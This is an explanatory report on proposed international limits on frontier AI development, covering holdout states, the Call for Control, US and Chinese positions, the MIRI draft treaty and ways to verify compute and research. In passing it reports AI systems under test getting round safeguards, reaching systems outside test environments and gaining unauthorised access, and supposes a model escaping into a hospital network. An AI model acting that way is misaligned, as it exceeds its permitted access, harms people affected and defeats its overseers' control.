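# International limits on frontier AI development when some major states refuse to join

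## What is a sectoral limit on frontier AI development?

A sectoral limit on frontier AI development is a binding international rule that forbids or caps the building of the most capable AI systems, under an agreement that covers only that activity. No such rule exists as of December 2026, though researchers have drafted several. Those who want limits hope to prevent loss of human control over AI systems, misuse of those systems (to engineer a pandemic, for instance) and conflict between states. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) lists all three among the risks. Limits would also mean giving up benefits that more capable AI might bring. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, points to faster drug design, earlier detection of breast cancer and wider access to education. *Key Risk Factors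 for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), also by the Panel, uses "loss of control" for cases where an AI system acts autonomously and people have no dependable way to steer, restrict or shut it down.

### Frontier AI, training compute and chips

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can write code, answer questions about biology and summarise a contract, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as reading mammograms. The frontier moves quickly enough that a model that led the field three years ago is now far behind. According to the Panel, the best models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level scientific reasoning, rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95% in 2026.

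Developers train such a model by running an enormous quantity of text, code and other data through a network of adjustable numbers and correcting those numbers a little at each step. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). AI chips are specialised processors that do this arithmetic quickly.

Large training runs need many chips because a small number would take years. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, 16 H100 chips from the American company NVIDIA need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, required 300 times as much computation, which would have taken the same 16 chips almost six years. *The Closing Window*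 (Barnett, 2026) puts the number of chips needed for a frontier model at 10,000 or even 100,000. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones (United Nations, *Verification of Frontier AI*, 2025), and the Dutch company ASML supplies the lithography machines that print their circuits.

### Why negotiators pick one sector

A sectoral agreement governs one industry, technology or activity. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, by contrast, was a general agreement. It gave each rich country a single target for its greenhouse gas emissions, whether from power stations, farms or cars, and let the government choose where to cut. The national totals excluded fuel for international shipping and aviation, partly because, as Bodansky (2007) explains in *International Sectoral Agreements in a Post-2012 Climate Framework*, it is hard to say which country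 a ship's emissions belong to. An agreement that covered only ship emissions, but did so worldwide, would be sectoral. Barrett (2022), in *Getting to Zero*, also distinguishes between cutting emissions by country and cutting them by sector, globally.

Bodansky concedes that a general agreement is better in theory. It lets each country cut emissions wherever that is cheapest, while a rule for one sector can push emissions into other sectors. But a sectoral agreement has a better chance of getting the important states to sign, because in many industries only a few states matter, and a smaller group with more interests in common can negotiate more easily. When Bodansky wrote, six countries made nearly three-quarters of the world's steel. Twelve accounted for 82% of aluminium production, a figure Barrett (2008) uses in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* to argue that aluminium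 should have its own treaty.

A sectoral limit also works better when everyone can recognise and measure the regulated activity. Cement meets this condition because producers everywhere use similar processes and have agreed how to measure emissions, whereas poor data make land use hard to measure.

Penalties are the part of the case that matters most for states that refuse to join. Suppose the parties to a general climate treaty threaten broad trade restrictions against a country that stays out. The threat has to be severe to work, but Barrett notes that threats usually become less credible as they become more severe, and this one could start a trade war. Suppose instead that the treaty covers only aluminium. Governments that have made their own smelters pay for cleaner production have a strong reason to keep out metal from smelters that have not, because otherwise production moves abroad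 (economists call this leakage). The penalty falls on the same good that the treaty regulates, and the states that impose it gain from doing so. Barrett adds the condition that poorer countries should get money to help them comply, because otherwise the penalty will look like bullying.

AI as a whole is far too broad to fit this pattern. The Panel compares its breadth to that of the steam engine or electricity, and more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. Frontier model development is far narrower. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, institutions in China 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States also held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%.

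Training at this scale also leaves physical traces. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, repeat an earlier finding that compute is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that outsiders can find it, withhold it and measure it. Chips are traded across borders, so governments can refuse to sell them.

The comparison with aluminium is weaker for the finished product. A smelter has to ship its metal through a port, but an AI company can sell its model's answers over the internet or give the whole model away as a file. Penalties are therefore easier to apply to the chips an AI company uses than to its product.

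### Limits, duties to test, and rules on use

A development limit is a rule that forbids or caps the building of certain AI systems. The draft treaty on superintelligence, for example, would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Finke expects models to keep improving under such a cap, because developers would find better data and more efficient methods. For this reason, Barnett would also restrict some kinds of research.

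Development limits differ from duties to test and report, though people often confuse the two. Under a duty to test and report, a company may build any model it likes if it tests the model and reports the results. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published in September, mostly proposes duties of this kind despite its title, and it proposes no limit on what anyone may build. Its 22 signatories, most of them heads of state or government, want mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

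Rules on use, by contrast, govern what people do with a finished model. A ban on letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons, for example, would leave the model itself legal.

A legal text can use a compute threshold either to impose duties on developers or to limit development. The EU's AI Act puts general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP in a class with "systemic risk" and gives their developers extra duties, but it still allows them to build the models. The draft treaty bans training at a tenth of that threshold. Some proposals combine both kinds of rule. Scholefield and colleagues would require audits above a compute threshold and would let an international network of AI safety institutes pause development when they judge the risk unacceptable. This amounts to a duty to test unless the developer fails the audit, in which case it becomes a development limit.

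The phrase "an international agency for AI" is just as ambiguous. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new bodies and sorted them into seven models, only one of which is mainly for enforcing standards or restrictions. Institutions based on the other six would build scientific consensus, set norms, coordinate national policies, respond to emergencies, run joint research or share benefits. A government can support most of these functions and still oppose any limit.

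Advocates of development limits target the training stage because they expect later stages to be much harder to police. Barnett points out that a model that took 10,000 chips to train can run on a few. The leading open models fit into roughly a terabyte, about the capacity of a laptop's disk. A state that had deleted every copy of such a model might have no way to prove it to its rivals.

### Parties, non-parties and holdouts

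A party is a state that an agreement legally binds. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so nearly every treaty has non-parties. Parties do not always comply. Canada was a party to the Kyoto Protocol, but in 2005 its emissions were 30% above its target. The United States declined to ratify the protocol, so it had no binding target.

A holdout is a non-party whose absence affects whether an agreement achieves its purpose. Most non-parties do little damage. Andorra, for example, was still outside the UN's framework convention on climate change when Barrett wrote in 2008, with little effect on the climate. The United States was a holdout from Kyoto. Canada and Japan worried that polluting production would shift to countries without limits, and before ratifying they insisted on generous accounting for the carbon that their land and forests absorb, which weakened the whole agreement.

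For frontier AI, how much a holdout matters depends heavily on whether it has no means of building frontier AI, controls an input that builders need, or has frontier developers of its own. Three hypothetical countries show why.

Suppose Avela, a country with cheap hydroelectric power but no chip factory or AI company, refuses to join an agreement that caps training compute. The refusal has no immediate effect, because nobody in Avela can train a frontier model. It matters only because of the data centres Avela could host. A company from a party state might ship 50,000 chips there and train a model that its own government forbids, or Avela's government might buy the chips itself. Finke considers a case much like the second and notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months, so other states would have little time to react. But Avela would need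 to buy its chips abroad, so if all the states that make chips are parties and refuse to supply it, its refusal stays mostly harmless. Barnett thinks that other states could manage a small number of such holdouts through pressure, and that the danger is a large stock of untracked chips building up among them.

Borvia has no frontier developers either, but its factories make most of the world's AI chips. Its refusal does much more damage to the agreement than Avela's, because Borvia will sell to anyone and the parties can no longer keep chips out of Avela or any other country that stays outside. The parties may still have some leverage over Borvia, because its factories would probably need machines or designs from suppliers in a country that had joined. The Panel finds that, in the real supply chain, a single company has 80% or more of the world market in each of chip design, leading-edge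 manufacture and the most advanced lithography machines.

Castrel has two companies that already train frontier models, in data centres full of chips that they own. The agreement can fail here without anything moving abroad, because the activity that the parties wanted to stop continues inside Castrel. If the parties cut off chip sales, they may slow the next data centre, but the existing ones will keep running. Finke assumes that the important risks fall on all of humanity whichever state builds the models. On that assumption, the parties would give up the benefits of building while still facing much of the danger. Castrel would also pull ahead of them. Barnett warns that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, and a government that sees this happening may start to question why it joined.

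Real countries don't fit these types exactly. The United States resembles Castrel and much of Borvia, because its companies train frontier models and design most of the chips. In Finke's scenario, the NATO members and China are inside the agreement, while the states outside it have some capacity to build frontier AI but much less, which places them somewhere between Avela and Castrel. A country can also change type. With 50,000 chips installed and a few dozen good engineers on contract, Avela would already be on its way to becoming another Castrel.

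## Which states want limits, and which refuse?

Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, whose governments disagree about international oversight of AI. The US government rejects international control of AI. China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Finland and Norway lead a group of smaller powers that wants UN members to explore an international institution for frontier AI. None of these governments has made a binding commitment to limit development.

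A government may refuse a limit for one of several reasons. It may oppose any limit, because it thinks the danger is exaggerated or doesn't want to lose the benefits. It may be willing to accept a limit but not to go first, because it fears that a rival will keep building. Or it may be willing to pass its own laws, and perhaps make a deal with a rival, but not to give a UN body authority over its companies. Better verification could win over a government that fears cheating, but it wouldn't persuade one that sees no danger, and it might put off one that dislikes foreign inspectors.

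### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call on 21 September 2026, the day before Donald Trump addressed the UN General Assembly. One reason given in the text, on the Finnish president's website, is that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained access to real-world systems without permission. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre told the Norwegian outlet VG that worries voiced by AI companies' own representatives had prompted the initiative.

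The signatories ask companies to test before release, adopt transparent safety protocols, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share incident reports, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN members only to "explore creating" an institution with capability thresholds.

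At the launch there were 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen as President of the European Commission. The other 19 countries were Norway, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain, Moldova, Türkiye, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Australia and Canada. More leaders have joined since.

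Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the list of signatories. India, Japan and South Korea were missing too. Von der Leyen signed, but 19 of the EU's 27 member states had no leader of their own on the list. The group includes the Netherlands, where ASML is based, so it has some leverage over the chip supply.

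The Call has no legal force, and its text stops short of demanding binding safety measures, though some press reports described it that way. As the Hindustan Times notes, it creates no agency, sets no thresholds and establishes no global testing regime. It also leaves open what would happen once a system had crossed a threshold. If a company reported that its newest model could do AI research without human help, the new institution's members could order a halt, ask for more tests or issue a statement. Only the halt would limit development, and the Call does not settle whether the members would have the power to order one.

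Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the Call on the day of its launch. A few days earlier, he had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

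### The United States

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. In the extracts that RedState's *Trump* (2026) reproduces, he argued mainly from competition, saying that whoever wins at AI "wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". He said he would not stifle something that many people expect to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and that the Department of Justice and other law enforcement bodies could rein it in if anything went wrong.

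Trump also denied that the danger was serious. According to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*, he said that the people now warning that AI would kill everyone had also predicted death from global warming within 12 years. Even if some of them had, a bad climate forecast would be poor evidence about AI. But his view matters politically, because a president who holds it has no reason to want a limit, even if China complied fully.

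In the same speech, Trump announced that his government would call AI "super intelligence" from then on, and on 29 September he signed an executive order to that effect (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The draft treaty on superintelligence uses the word more narrowly, for AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. When American officials reject control of "superintelligence", they mean control of AI in general, including today's chatbots.

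Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, stressed sovereignty when he put the US case to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He accepted international dialogue but said that it "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to Anews' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026). Americans' elected representatives would regulate AI for Americans, he said, and other countries should do the same for their own people. He also said that Washington had already worked with frontier labs on testing, set up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities, and clarified which existing laws covered harmful uses, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. At the same meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged states to cooperate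 on the risks.

Before the Call, at a summit in India in February 2026, Kratsios had already said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, and had argued that bureaucracy and centralised control would hold back its adoption (Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* carries the speech). The argument from sovereignty alone would leave room for a strict American law, or even for a deal with China that created no new body. But Kratsios also told the Security Council that there was no reason to pause development, so for now the administration rejects limits on development as well as global governance.

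David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", bases his argument much more on China. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*, from May 2026, he said that talks with Beijing were worthwhile but could achieve only limited results, because each country still had to protect itself from the other. He thought the real problem was Chinese and other models, rather than American labs, and expected those models to have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months. Anyone who distrusts China this much will ask how Washington could tell whether Chinese labs were obeying a limit, since otherwise American companies might stop while Chinese ones carried on in secret.

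This is an objection to accepting limits first, or to accepting them jointly on trust, and reliable verification would answer much of it. It would not answer everything, even for Sacks, who told CBS News in September that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

A week after his UN speech, Trump signed a voluntary accord with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. A company that trains a frontier model should monitor the model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the model doesn't break into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and so should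 an outside auditor. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems outside the test environment.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" have the four layers, and that the word "will" appears only in their promise to meet regularly. A company could therefore skip the outside audit without breaking a promise. The heads of Microsoft and AMD came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met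 Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The text allows that the measures might one day become law, but even then the United States would have duties to test and report and no limit on development. The measures overlap a good deal with the Finnish and Norwegian initiative, which also asks companies for independent evaluation. On testing, Washington and the signatories of the Call disagree less over what a careful company should do than over whether anyone may compel companies to do it, and whether other countries should have a role in that.

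### China

The Chinese government is much friendlier to international institutions than the Trump administration is. Gold (2026) observes in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasts even with Xi Jinping's position. In July 2026, Xi said that no single country should dominate AI and urged countries to cooperate on its development. In late 2024, he had agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, which limits the use of AI rather than its development.

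China has also proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal in Shanghai in July 2025 and presented it largely as a way to coordinate rules and share AI technology with developing countries. Such a body could be useful without restricting any training runs.

Official Chinese language about the danger has become stronger. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. It suggests that the Party now takes loss of control seriously, or at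 least wants its officials to. But the essay does not commit the government to anything, and supporting UN oversight does not mean offering to stop building frontier models.

Beijing's main worry about limits seems to be that Washington would use them to hold China back. At the two governments' first formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry, which include chip export controls. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development if the deal would leave China permanently in second place.

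Whether a limit would do that depends on its design. If both countries agreed to slow down by the same proportion, the American lead would survive. But under a fixed ceiling on training compute, Chinese developers could keep building until they reached it, while American companies already there would have to wait. Beijing might therefore prefer the ceiling and Washington might reject it. American companies would still keep the models they had trained before the ceiling took effect.

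### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In his speech to the General Assembly, Guterres asked the United States and China for a dialogue like the one between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for communicating about incidents, and they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

None of this limits development. Suppose a model being tested at a Chinese lab escapes its test environment and breaks into an American hospital network. With a working channel, Beijing could tell Washington that the break-in was an accident before anyone treated it as an attack, and the two could share technical details to stop the damage. But the channel wouldn't prevent the lab from starting to train a larger model the next day. It may still make a later limit easier to negotiate, because officials who have handled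 a few incidents together will have a better idea of whom to call and what to believe.

### France, Britain and India

France was not on the Call's launch list, but its president, Emmanuel Macron, wants an international organisation for AI. He argued in September that a few people should not control the best models and decide for all of humanity, and that developing these models should not lead to a loss of control. 24 Chasa's *Макрон иска създаване на международна организация за контрол на изкуствения интелект* reports that the far-left leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon backed him. Mélenchon is a candidate to succeed Macron in 2027.

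Macron followed this with a remote meeting of governments and companies on 9 November. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the resulting text commits developers to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. At the meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported exchanges on risk assessment but said states could choose different ways to monitor models. Stubb confirmed Finland's support.

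Britain also took part. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, and said he wanted to advance international standards. He also spoke of the benefits he expects from AI in treating cancer and dementia. He supported testing and common standards but did not call for limits on development.

India has so far prioritised access to AI over restricting it. Its national governance guidelines of November 2025 rely mostly on existing law. India also has an interest in good terms with American suppliers. At the February summit in India, Kratsios reminded his audience that Trump had scrapped export rules that placed India in a "second tier" of partners. India could see a cap adopted before it has its own frontier developer as similar to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it has always refused to sign because the treaty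 recognises only five states as nuclear powers.

Trump will host the next large meeting, the G20 summit in Miami, on 14 and 15 December 2026. Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, and Burnham has said he will put AI at the top of its agenda.

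## What could be limited, and could compliance be checked?

An agreement could limit how much computation goes into a model, what the model can do, who may build it, or the research that leads to better models. Limits on computation are the easiest to check, because large training runs need thousands of chips. Limits on research are the hardest to check, which is a serious problem because a cap on computation gradually stops working if research continues.

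### Four kinds of limit

Governments can apply a cap on training compute before a training run starts, because a developer has to know roughly how much computation the run will need before booking the chips. It is much less clear where to set the cap. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international agreements and found thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000. A cap stops developers from improving models by making them bigger, but it doesn't limit gains from more efficient methods. It would block a large, harmless model unless the rules made an exception.

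A ban on defined capabilities would target the danger directly. States might forbid any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, however little compute was used to train it. But nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so a developer might discover that a model was illegal only after training it. The tests are also hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model may be able to answer questions about biology without being able to help someone build a weapon.

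A licence system lets developers go above a threshold if they get permission first. Cloud companies could help enforce it by refusing to rent chips to anyone without a licence. This is more flexible than a cap, since the regulator could approve a large model for reading medical scans and turn down a general one of the same size. But the regulator would have to rely on the same imperfect tests, and the system would not cover models below the threshold.

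Restrictions on research would target the more efficient methods that a cap misses. They would also interfere most with ordinary scientific work, and they are hard to enforce because a few people with common hardware may be able to work out a new method.

### The MIRI draft

The fullest attempt to turn these ideas into law is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. They think AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before building it, and want a halt that might last decades. Their draft combines a compute cap, a licence and research restrictions, with the United States and China in charge.

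Article IV sorts training runs by size. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone can train without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must report the run in advance, with all its code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing at the site. They can approve only methods on an official list, and the agreement's technical body can order a pause if the model starts to show worrying abilities. Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

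The cap is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. Since many of them are free to download, the draft doesn't ban their use, but it limits any further training of them to 10²³ FLOP.

Article V is meant to prevent training in secret. It covers any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own one. Chips count as a cluster if they are in the same place, work on a job together or are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second. Each party would have 120 days to find every such cluster on its territory and bring it into a declared site. Companies would still own their chips, and big data centres would stay where they are, but a university with 40 chips in a basement might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. Each party would keep a register of its chips'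 locations and serial numbers, updated every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Other articles deny chips to non-parties and require a state that leaves the agreement to give up its clusters.

The 120 days look optimistic even by MIRI's account. In an appendix to its draft, MIRI expects authorities to register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but allows two years for the smallest clusters.

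Article VIII would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to train across scattered sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. If the technical body classed a topic as prohibited, parties would have to stop people from funding it, publishing on it or teaching it. This has some precedent in American law, which since 1946 has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret by default, even when a private company creates it. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional, and a ban on AI papers would raise the same question for many more people.

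### Oversight instead of a halt

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a system of audits and pauses that would let frontier development continue under supervision. They don't name a threshold for testing, but would have national AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models, set and revise one. An institute would test each model above the threshold at intervals during training, with some access to its inner workings, and accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management.

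A government that wants the benefits of AI would find this treaty much easier to sign, but the tests would have to establish far more. MIRI's cap depends mainly on counting operations, whereas the institutes would have to judge whether a model might escape human control. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Tests that need deep access would also probably fall to the institute in the developer's own country. China would then have to accept an American finding that an American model was safe, and the United States would have to do the same for Chinese models.

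### How quickly a fixed cap loosens

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's top speed in the number format that the MIRI draft uses as its yardstick. One chip then does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, and reaching 10²⁴ takes about 29,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips for 29 days. (The MIRI draft assumes that developers would use a faster, less precise format, which cuts the total to about 11,700 chip-days.)

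If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, then after two years, matching a model that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP would take only a ninth as much. That is 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the cap, or about 3,200 chip-days. The 1,000 chips could finish the run in just over three days. The table repeats the calculation for other cluster sizes and adds MIRI's view of how easy each would be to find.

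| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for the same capability two years later | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 46 minutes | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 3 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 289 days | 32 days | Possibly quite difficult |
| 16 | 5 years | 200 days | Difficult |

A cluster of 16 chips is just small enough to escape monitoring under the draft. At first its owner would need five years to reach the cap, which is hardly worth trying, but two years later the same capability would take 200 days. The technical body could lower the thresholds in response, but authorities would then have to find many more clusters, and smaller ones.

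### Finding the chips

A large data centre is very hard to hide. An H100 chip uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling, and they need substations and transmission lines that satellites can photograph. MIRI's researchers suggest inspecting aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of power, in case someone has turned one into a secret data centre. Satellites are only somewhat useful for finding a data centre with 1,000 chips, and no help for finding one with 100.

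To find smaller clusters, authorities would have to rely on sales records and interviews. Inspectors could compare chip makers' and server companies' records of who bought the chips with what each state had declared. They could also ask technicians who install cooling systems where they had worked. Smuggled chips are harder to trace. MIRI's researchers think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If only 1% of the lower figure stayed hidden, that would be 1,000 chips, enough for an illegal training run every month.

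*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes a check on chips already exported. An export authority would tell a buyer at short notice to return some of them, which would be difficult for a buyer who had secretly resold them. Authorities don't use this method yet, but could introduce it with existing rules and technology. It would detect smuggling but not prevent it, and could serve as a trial for methods that a later treaty might need.

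A party with intelligence about a possible hidden site could request a challenge inspection under Article X of the MIRI draft. The inspected state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and no state would face more than 20 such inspections a year. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would keep using their own satellites and spies, but they might still not learn what was at the site.

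### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell training from inference (running a finished model to answer questions or do other work). The MIRI draft would allow inference on existing models. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slower cables would make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could also measure power use, install tamper-proof cameras and rerun some of the jobs the operator had declared to see whether the results matched. If too much doubt remained, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

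Special hardware could do some of this work. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a security processor, attached to each AI chip, that could prove what the chip had been doing or block forbidden jobs. They expect existing commercial designs to fall short, because manufacturers rush chips to market and don't usually design them to resist a hostile government. States might also suspect each other of building in back doors. To guard against this, two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results. Inspectors would also need to check production. If they thoroughly tested one device in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones.

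This hardware is not ready for a treaty. MIRI's researchers, drawing on a 2024 estimate, expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop, and longer to reach most chips. In August 2026, Barnett wrote that monitoring mechanisms still had to get beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible way to verify an agreement, followed by remote sensing, inspections and, last, hardware.

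A treaty that took effect next year would therefore need inspectors inside the data centres. Commercial operators might accept them, but armed forces would be much more reluctant. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce limits through hardware, considers only technical feasibility. It sets aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that may well decide whether armed forces admit foreign inspectors.

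Inference may no longer be harmless, even when it isn't a cover for training. The MIRI draft allows it partly because, in August 2025, existing models didn't seem able to do much to advance AI research. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading labs, so a data centre that only runs inference might still be helping to design the next model.

### Checking research

Under Article IX of the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where people with relevant experience worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This could be practical because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred of them are critical to frontier work. If 30 of those critical staff left their jobs in the same month and could not be reached, somebody would probably notice. But around 70,000 people attend the top AI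 conferences, and a small group with an unusual idea might well escape attention.

Whistleblowers could help expose a secret project. The draft offers them and their families asylum, and it cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting a violation. Asylum would be less useful to someone who couldn't leave the country.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds checks on AI systems themselves. Inspectors would review the code and data for training runs, and software would screen all requests to models and all their outputs for signs of forbidden research. These checks work only on chips that authorities already monitor, and the screening would cover a huge amount of private and commercial material. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the MIRI proposal, Scher acknowledges that it is difficult to tell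 benign AI activity from dangerous activity.

### What could make limits unenforceable

Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, argues that governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. But a treaty can fail if inspectors miss too many chips, and the number they miss can grow even while it remains a small share of the total. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips. Better ways of training across scattered sites would add to the danger, because a developer could combine many clusters that were each small enough to be legal.

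The compute needed to reach a given capability falls every year, by a factor that estimates put between 3 and 60. How long a treaty would stay effective depends heavily on the true rate. If the factor is 3, it would take almost four years before an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could reach, in one month of computing, a capability that required 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty began. If it is 60, this would take one year. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months.

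The release of a dangerous model would be even harder to deal with. Thousands of people could download it and run it on clusters too small to monitor, and a cap agreed afterwards would only affect its successors. Even if the developer kept the model private, other states couldn't be sure it had been fully deleted, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips.

Barnett thinks better algorithms and dangerous models are almost impossible to undo, while a government that refuses inspections can change its mind. Since there may be no clear warning before it is too late, he wants governments to start requiring new chips to report their location and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips now. This advice is unsurprising because Barnett's institute wants a halt, and a government that sees little danger may not want to pay for it. But these measures wouldn't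 commit anyone to a halt, and they would be much harder to introduce once the chips had spread.

### Could Washington check on Beijing?

David Sacks's distrust of China leads to the objection that Washington couldn't detect cheating. He has used a related argument against regulation at home. In July 2026, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3, Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) summarized his view as that America was building "approval gates that Beijing will never walk through". He is right that American regulation doesn't bind Chinese labs. A treaty could bind them, but only verification would show whether they were complying.

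Verification looks feasible for the largest training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. At the chip speed used above, a run of that size takes 100,000 chips 29 days, and a site with that many chips is easy to find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need almost eight years. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact can work without trust, as long as each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive checks on their nuclear weapons despite deep distrust, and the START I treaty led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

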